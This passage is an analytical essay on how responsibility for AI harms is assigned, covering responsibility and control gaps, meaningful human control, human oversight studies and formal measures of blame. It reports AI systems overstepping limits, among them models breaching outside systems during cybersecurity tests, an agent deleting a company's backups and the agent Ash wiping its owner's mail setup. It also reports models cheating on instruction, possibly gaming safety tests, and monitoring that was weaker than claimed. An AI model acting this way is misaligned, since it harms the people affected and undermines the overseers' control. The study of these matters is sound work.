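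The third difficulty, acknowledged in the chapter, is that its argument covers only consequences that people foresaw or should have foreseen. If a system causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, there may be a responsibility gap after all.

### When a bridge collapses

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some harm, and deny that this is a moral problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Simpson and Müller argue that society tolerates occasional bridge collapses when everyone involved took all reasonable precautions. It should treat AI systems the same way, they argue, so long as the systems lower the overall risk and minimise the risk to each person. On their view, engineers must also keep the failure rate as low as is technologically feasible.

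Simpson and Müller's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that someone must be to blame for every death. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller assume what is in dispute, that we can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. They also object to "technologically feasible" as the test, because it lets engineers decide what the public should tolerate. Courts once relied exclusively on medical opinion to decide whether a doctor had been negligent, but they have been moving away from this, partly because professional opinion can reflect the interests of the profession.

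An accident that nobody can be blamed for is easier to accept when people outside the industry have set a standard and somebody has checked that the developer met it. Without such a standard, a developer's claim to have done everything reasonable is hard to assess. Regulators and courts can fix this part of the problem, though it will take them some time.

### A problem of finding out

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates two problems that are easy to confuse. In the first, somebody is responsible but we do not know who, as when someone steps in chewing gum that an unknown person dropped. In the second, which Matthias and Sparrow have in mind, we could know every fact and still find nobody responsible. Harms with many contributors are often the first kind of problem, because investigators have to work out each person's share.

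Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Logs, incident reports and a right to inspect them can help identify a culprit only if there is one. In the PocketOS case, the permissions, the command and the location of the backups were all known within days, and people argued mainly about how to judge these facts.

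Many apparent gaps in responsibility are failures of investigation, but this doesn't make them less serious. Victims may not care much whether nobody was at fault or the party at fault can't be identified. A customer who cannot discover which of five firms was careless is as badly off as one whom nobody wronged, and perhaps more frustrated. A firm that expects to stay hidden also has little reason to be careful.

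### Gaps in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps, only control gaps. In their view, either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or somebody such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame for it. A control gap is a lack of adequate control. It exists when a machine operates above a morally acceptable level of risk, even if the machine has not yet hurt anybody.

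Starting from control rather than blame has a practical advantage, because testers can find a control gap without waiting for an accident.

Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that this argument rules out a gap by definition. If blame is missing only when somebody deserves it, no harm can call for blame that nobody deserves. Sparrow meant the bombing of surrendering soldiers to be a harm of this kind. It looks like a crime rather than an accident, and classing it with collapsed bridges is uncomfortable. But the discomfort may come from imagining the aircraft as a pilot. If the machine has no guilty mind, perhaps the bombing is more like a terrible malfunction, and the only wrongdoer is whoever deployed an inadequate machine.

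On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, too, somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable and make sure that the machine meets it. If nobody sees this as their job, the control gap is also a gap in active responsibility.

### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher has argued in later work that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option seriously wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may blame her. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people some of this guilt and blame. He does not think this is right in every case, because delegation also has drawbacks.

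*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a different reason not to fear every gap. Two purposes of holding people responsible are to prevent the harm from happening again and to affirm the victim's dignity. A programmer may be able to prevent a repetition by repairing the system, even if nobody deserves punishment, and a funeral can affirm the dignity of a dead soldier. But somebody must have a reason to make the repair, and a funeral does not tell the family what happened, which is often what they most want to know.

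Danaher's argument is most persuasive when the dilemma is real and the people who delegate have no personal stake in the result. Even then, the hospital would have chosen the machine and the rule it follows, so it would owe the families an account of both. The danger is that people will find delegation just as comfortable when the choice is not tragic and they just want to do something wrong.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. Of those who used the machine, some wrote an explicit rule for each number, others picked a set of example reports for it to learn from, and the rest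 set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| By a machine given a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were much the same.

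Köbis and colleagues think that the dial and the examples let participants get a dishonest result without spelling out the dishonesty. That is plausible, but the researchers were surprised that honesty also fell among participants who wrote explicit rules, and the answers to their questions about moral emotions had no clear interpretation. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

They then compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. In the die-roll task, there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. Across this task and a second one about evading tax, human agents told to cheat fully did so about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while machines did so about 60% to 95% of the time. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old as of December 2026, so the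 machine figures may not hold for current systems. The human refusals still matter because delegating to a machine removes a person who might have refused.

Everyone in the die-roll studies bore some responsibility, because somebody who turns a dial to "maximize profit" has made a choice and can guess what it will do. The machine behind the dial was a simple algorithm that changed numbers until they reached a target. It did not learn, so Matthias's argument does not apply to it, yet people still acted as though they were less responsible. An organisation that welcomes a responsibility gap for its hardest decisions should expect its staff to use the same arrangement for convenient ones.

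### Whom do people blame?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a fictional bank robbery. A user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system hacks into hundreds of bank accounts without being told to. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result.

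In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the AI scored 80 for causing the losses and Brown scored 42. For blame, the AI scored 78 and Brown 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. When Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, he scored 87 for blame and the AI 47. The scores were about the same whether the AI chose only the method or both the goal and the method.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown decided to rob the bank. People do blame machines, but they blame a human more for the same decision. Brown scored 94 for blame, and an AI that had decided to rob the bank scored 74.

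The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version Brown orders the hacking, and the developer has released the system despite finding in tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other version Brown asks only for money, and the developer has failed to run adequate security tests. The average ratings from 159 participants were:

| Story | Rating | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
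| User orders the hacking; developer ignored test results | Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| | Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| | Foresight | 71 | 53 | 81 |
| User asks only for money; developer tested too little | Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| | Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| | Foresight | 25 | 61 | 62 |

The developer's scores for cause and blame hardly changed between the stories, even though the AI became a main cause in the second. Adding the developer to that story also lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36, even though the new version gave participants another reason to criticise Brown, who had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly.

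In a fifth experiment, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, reduced Brown's blame from 50 to 28. It seems users can look less guilty simply because somebody has described the machinery in more detail. Courts should probably keep this in mind when they hear a long technical account of an accident.

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results do show that people will readily blame a developer for something an autonomous system did. But Matthias claimed that such blame would be unjust, and a survey cannot settle that. The developer was also plainly at fault in both stories. The experiments did not include the hard case for the theory, a developer who ran every sensible test and still released a system that robbed a bank. High blame ratings for that developer might be a sign of the scapegoating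 that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear.

### Which gaps remain?

A culpability gap remains when a system that everyone handled with care causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, and it should shrink with experience. After the first well-publicised case of an agent deleting a company's backups, no developer or host can call the next one unforeseeable. But new abilities will keep producing first cases, which matter most when the harm is severe.

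Harm for which nobody can be blamed leaves a "gap" only if the harm calls for blame. Nobody thinks that an earthquake leaves one. An AI system that breaks into a bank does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and study participants gave it high scores for blame, although it can neither pay compensation nor be sorry. People will probably keep wanting someone to blame in such cases, but it would be wrong to blame an employee merely for being closest to the system.

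The gap in moral accountability also remains, because denying that there is a gap in blame does not make an opaque system easier to understand. A developer who is fully to blame for releasing a model too early may still be unable to explain why the model chose one action over another. The developer can explain why it released the model and what it knew at the time, which is enough to judge its conduct but may not satisfy a patient who wants to know the reasons for a diagnosis. The public accountability gap is easier to close, at least where it comes from secrecy, because a government can refuse to buy a system unless the contractor agrees to explain the system's decisions.

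The gap in active responsibility is the most worrying of the four. Those who say that releasing an unpredictable system is a controlled choice are relying on somebody to learn about the risks and be prepared to delay. A manager who thinks that safety is another department's job can fairly be blamed after an accident, but the blame comes too late to prevent it.

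## What counts as control over an AI system, and how much of it exists?

Anyone whose job is to prevent an AI system from doing harm needs some real power over it. Being present while it runs is not enough, because the person may be able to influence only a minor part of what happens, or may know so little that they just press a button when a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from these problems. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had made "meaningful human control" a popular demand, but neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what it meant.

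Their theory extends guidance control, the idea that people control an action when it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. They apply this idea to a machine, its operators and its surroundings together, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later proposed these conditions as a remedy for responsibility gaps.

### Tracking and tracing

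One can test whether a system tracks the reasons of the relevant people and the facts around it by asking whether it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It labels every picture correctly, but only because the wolves in its pictures usually stand in snow. The program is tracking the snow rather than the animal, so it will label a husky in snow as a wolf.

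This test is stricter than the one engineers often use. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) compares this test with a well-known model that divides driving into three levels: planning the route, manoeuvring in traffic, and steering and braking. On that model, someone who types an address into an automated car might count as controlling it merely because it takes her there.

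The relevant people do not have to be the operators. An automated car should obey the legislature's traffic rules even if its driver would prefer to speed. Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane. Similarly, a hosting company can ask for confirmation before it deletes a storage volume, which makes the deletion depend more closely on what the customer wants without changing the AI model.

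The tracing condition requires that somebody understand, or be in a position to understand, both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the main purpose of tracing is to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only to find somebody to blame after one.

A system can meet either condition without the other. One example, adapted from a case that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss, is a car that drives itself on motorways. It keeps its distance, obeys the signs, slows for roadworks and takes the exit the driver wants. It would do so in any conditions a motorway is likely to present, so it meets the tracking condition there. Tracing fails even before anything goes wrong, because nobody both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it. The manufacturer knows that the car copes badly with ordinary junctions,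 but its terms make the driver responsible for every accident. The driver accepts this and believes that the car can handle almost anything. When the car leaves the motorway, nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to take over in time.

Suppose an engineer uses the wolf-and-husky program in an alarm that scares wolves away from a farm. She knows that such programs can respond to a picture's background, she has the tools to check whether this one does, and she accepts that the farmer will hold her responsible. She installs it without checking. After the first snowfall, the alarm drives away the farmer's husky. The tracing condition holds because the failure leads back to the engineer. Tracking fails because the alarm responds to snow, which nobody wanted it to do. The farmer can fairly blame her, but the alarm will keep driving the dog away until somebody fixes it.

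Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants and she understands it, so it is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty.

The phrase "in a position to understand" is a weakness in the theory. Railway documented that it kept backups on the same volume as the data, so PocketOS's founder was arguably in a position to understand what a deletion would do. If a sentence in a manual is enough, nearly every product will meet half of the tracing condition, and the condition will prevent very little.

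### Which reasons should a machine respond to?

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "responding to human reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

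Researchers who try to turn the theory into design requirements mostly talk about tracking people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. The theory gets much of its appeal from accounts of individual responsibility. On these accounts, a drug addict lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop, even though she responds perfectly well to her motivating reasons.

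Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete a volume that she believes contains test data, but it contains customers' bookings. An agent that tracks her intention will delete the bookings, while one that tracks her normative reasons will not, which she would certainly prefer. But an agent that acts on its own assessment of what its user has reason to do may also overrule her when she is right. It is better for the agent to show her what is on the volume and ask her to confirm, because this corrects her belief and leaves the decision to her.

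Veluwenkamp also criticises how some supporters of the theory assign responsibility. They say that if a vehicle fully responds to the driver's intentions, the driver is fully responsible for what it does. On many moral theories, however, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning that a fact that gives the operator a reason to act gives the designer the same reason. No set of reasons then belongs to the operator in particular, so knowing which reasons a vehicle tracks does not show who is responsible. For example, even if a drone follows the admirable principle of always minimising casualties, that does not settle who must answer if it kills somebody unjustly.

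Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with a popular family of theories. They could say that the system should track motivating reasons, and look for some other justification. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the system responds as it should. He prefers the last option, which seems the cleanest. On this view, a developer cannot show that its system is safe by naming the person responsible for it.

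### What an overseer needs

The tracing condition requires somebody to understand the system and their own role, but it is not very specific about what that person needs when the system starts to go wrong. Suppose an employee has to approve an agent's riskier actions. She needs:

- information about what the agent is about to do and what it would affect
- authority to refuse, without having to justify every delay to her manager
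- time to think before the action takes effect
- enough competence to recognise a bad action
- a means of stopping the agent that actually works

If she lacks any one of these, the others may be useless. For example, an expert with a stop button cannot prevent a nine-second deletion if she only learns about it afterwards.

Time is the hardest to provide, because speed is often the reason for using the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which pilots can override but normally defer to in a split-second emergency. Much of a pilot's responsibility is therefore to check before the flight that the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. She has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of this checking, and designers have a duty to make it possible.

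The European Union has written a version of these needs into law. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring and policing. It probably would not cover a coding agent like the one at PocketOS. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

| What an overseer needs | What Article 14 requires |
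|---|---|
| Information | The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly |
| Authority | Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| Time | Nothing specific, though oversight must be effective and match the system's risks and autonomy |
| Competence | The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output |
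| A means to stop | Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state |

The match is fairly close, except on time. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

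Most of Article 14, however, concerns what the provider must make possible. A provider has to "enable" an overseer to notice errors, "as appropriate and proportionate", but the article does not require anyone to show that overseers do notice them. This matters because overseers are supposed to catch the errors that the Act's other safeguards miss, and these are likely to be hard to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those safeguards, which include risk management, data governance and cybersecurity.

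### How well do people oversee machines?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He also thought the policies did some harm, because a nominal human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors to avoid blame. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to democratic review.

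Later experiments with newer systems have mostly supported his pessimism. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. In one group all six suggestions were sound, and in the other the researchers had put errors into three. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trained doctors let through a good many errors, which is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The trial did not test whether doctors do better with AI than without it.

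Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system that favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. They had full authority to ignore the system and no reason to hurry.

Doctors' competence can also decline as they use an AI tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, doctors whom a hospital relies on to catch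 the tool's mistakes may be gradually losing the skill to do so.

The evidence on coding agents is more mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may well be a better use of their attention, since people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them. But this approach works only for mistakes that unfold slowly or that somebody can reverse.

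Overseers in these studies usually had the authority to reject a machine's output, but they lacked the skill to recognise a bad one or the attention to look for it. Lawmakers can grant authority fairly easily, but it is harder for them to ensure that overseers stay vigilant.

### The nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

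One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts blamed the operators' mistakes, though the panel had not shown them the valve's actual position, which was what they most needed to know.

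The death of Elaine Herzberg is a more recent and less clear-cut case. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. An alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact.

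Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. A television show was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

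In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. She deserves some blame, because she had a working brake, the authority to use it and, if she had been watching, enough time. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine for hours while it almost always behaved correctly, which people do badly. The company had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded its drivers, which could have revealed inattention, but seldom checked the recordings. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, Vasquez carried the responsibility, while the people who understood the limits of the braking system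 were in Uber's offices.

Convicting Vasquez probably made other safety drivers put their phones away, but it could not change the software. After the crash, Uber made changes that Vasquez had no power to make. It removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in the car.

### How much control do developers have?

Developers have more control over a model than anyone further down the value chain, but less than many people assume. They can train it to behave in certain ways, but they have to test it to find out what it has learned.

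In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the anti-hacking safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

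Developers may also learn about such behaviour late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems, all separate from the OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had records of the January case for about seven months before anyone there knew about it and could respond.

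Training a model on the right lessons doesn't guarantee that it will apply them elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. This is encouraging, because giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training instead on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits. A developer that trains directly on its safety tests may therefore end up with good scores and little more control than before. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that the industry has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is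 hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tried to bring the evidence together. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It said it could be wrong if, for example, models recognise tests more often than it believed, or if abilities change suddenly as models grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) related to chemical and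 biological weapons.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

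The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and so relied on the company's own account of its models. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access to private data for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

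A low risk is therefore weak evidence of good control. A model that cannot do much damage is fairly safe even if its developer understands it poorly. Anthropic and its competitors are working to make their models more capable, so this source of safety will not last. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

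## How is one outcome divided among many contributors?

Developers only partly control their models, and they share that control with several other firms. When an AI system causes harm, each firm can usually point to a decision that somebody else made. So many people contribute to the outcome that it is hard to say what any one of them is responsible for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, as Braham and van Hees (2009) note in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*.

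Older industries often manage the problem by making one firm answer for each stage. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, give the example of an aircraft with a faulty engine. The airline can claim against the aircraft's manufacturer without finding out who supplied the engine, and the manufacturer can then claim against the supplier. Disputes arise between stages, when the manufacturer says the operator misused the product and the operator says it was defective. Such disputes are harder to settle for AI, partly because it may be unclear what anyone could expect of the system. The stages also overlap, since a developer may train the next version of a model on what users typed into the last one.

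### Open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers usually keeps the weights private, controls who can use the model and decides when to update it. Publishing the weights splits these roles. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, describes who then decides what. He founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and says he is firmly in favour of open weights. With the fine-tuner's and deployer's decisions added to his list, a model may pass through six sets of hands:

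| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train and test the model, what to document, and whether to publish the weights |
| Host of the weights | What to show about a model's origin, which security checks to run on files, and whether to restrict downloads |
| Fine-tuner | What further training to give the model, which may weaken the original safeguards |
| Product builder | Which data and tools the product can reach, which actions need approval, and what to log |
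| Deployer | Where to use the product, and what permissions it gets there |
| User | What to ask for |

One person can fill several of these roles, as when a hobbyist downloads a model, retrains it and runs it at home. Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer withdraw every copy, watch how people use them, or make sure its safeguards stay in place. Everyone further down the chain gains some control. A hospital, for example, can run the model without sending patients' data to the developer.

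### An agent wipes its owner's mail setup

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several AI agents their own machines and email accounts and had twenty researchers interact with them over two weeks, often trying to break them. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email.

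Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. It eventually offered to reset the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and did so again when Ash double-checked. Ash then wiped the mail setup on its machine, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand. The email with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault, but they list five candidates: Natalie, who made the request; Ash, the agent that carried it out; Chris, who had not configured access controls; the developers of OpenClaw, the software that turned the model into an agent; and the company that trained the model. OpenClaw's developers are on the list because Ash could use the machine's command line without restriction. But Shapira and colleagues describe this access as one of the choices they made for the project, so their laboratory may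 belong on the list too.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The simplest way to identify a cause is the but-for test, which counts a decision as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In Ash's case, nearly everyone's decisions count as causes, and the test does not rank them. If Natalie had not asked, if Chris had blocked instructions from other people, if Ash had lacked access to the command line, or if the model had refused, the mail setup would probably have survived.

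In other cases, the but-for test identifies no one as a cause. Suppose two firms' agents send commands to delete the same storage volume at the same moment. Either command alone would have deleted it. Each firm can truthfully say that the data would have disappeared anyway, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused the loss.

The NESS test, which Porter and colleagues take from legal theory, handles this better. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. One agent's command, together with its permission to delete, was enough to destroy the data, and the command was a necessary part of that set. The same is true of the other agent's command, so both are causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with an approach that uses equations to represent how events depend on each other. On both approaches,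 something either is a cause or is not.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use the equations to measure how close the outcome came to depending on an actor. The actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. If the actor was not a cause, the degree is 0.

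They illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes for the candidate was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

For the two agents that deleted the same volume, *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2, because the loss would have depended on either agent's command if the other had not sent one. If a loss instead needs three failures together (an agent's mistaken command, a key with too much authority, and backups on the same volume as the data), correcting any one of them would have saved a copy. *k* is then 0 for each failure, and whoever was behind it scores 1.

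Timing can greatly change the scores. If one delete command arrives a second before the other, it destroys the data and leaves nothing for the late one to delete. The firm behind the late command scores 0, even if it was just as careless. The other firm's score depends on how the analyst models the case, which the parties to a lawsuit would have good reason to dispute. The score is 1 if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the late command deleted nothing. It is 1/2 if the analyst rejects this as unrealistic, because the late command would have deleted the data on its own.

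The measure is also useful before an accident. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a score of 1 is critical, so engineers who want a system to tolerate faults should make sure that no component has a high score. Suppose three independent safeguards protect a database, and any one would be enough. While all three work, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the data's safety. If all three fail, each scores 1 for the loss, because any one would have prevented it. These scores fit how people behave around shared safeguards, since each firm can assume that the others will catch a mistake while nothing goes wrong, but after a loss none can say that its own failure made no difference.

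### What the actor knew

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, because it depends on what the actor knew before acting. An actor's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

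Suppose a hosting company leaves out a confirmation step, believing there is a 10% chance that the other failures needed for a loss will also occur. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 if they occur and 0 if they do not, so its degree of blame is 0.1. This measure rewards a company for not looking into its risks. Chockler and Halpern recognise the problem and suggest that a court may care more about what the actor should have known. By that standard, if the company should have known from its incident reports that the chance was 60%, its degree of blame is 0.6.

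The definitions deliberately leave out the actor's intentions and alternatives, so these numbers are still not moral verdicts. Chockler and Halpern say that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and, by their definition, to blame for them, but that judging his decision morally requires asking what else he could have done. A company that omitted a confirmation step because it would have delayed emergency repairs gets the same score as one that did not bother to include it.

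### Shares that add up

In the case of the three failures, the degrees of responsibility add up to 3. The total can exceed 1 because an outcome can depend completely on each of several people. Damages can't be assigned this way. If a customer lost $30,000 and three firms each paid the full amount, the customer would receive $90,000. A court may let the customer collect everything from one firm, but the three must still divide the $30,000 among themselves.

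In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now a standard way in game theory to divide an outcome. If contributors join one at a time, each one's Shapley share is the difference it makes on joining, averaged over every possible order. When all three failures are necessary, only the last to join brings about the loss. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each firm pays $10,000. When either of two delete commands is enough, the first to join brings about the loss, so each firm pays half.

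The two measures can also disagree about who contributed more. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a river in which 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish. Factory A has 20 kg, and factories B and C have 10 kg each. Suppose all three dump everything they have. A would have been decisive if B had held back, and B or C would have been decisive if A had held back, so each scores 1/2. But A's Shapley share is four times B's, because A can kill the fish by itself, while B makes a difference only if C has already dumped its pollutant and A has not.

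| Case | Degree of responsibility | Total | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failures, all necessary | 1 each | 3 | 1/3 each |
| Two delete commands, either sufficient | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each |
| An 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 11/6 | 1/11 each |
| Factories with 20, 10 and 10 kg | 1/2 each | 3/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |

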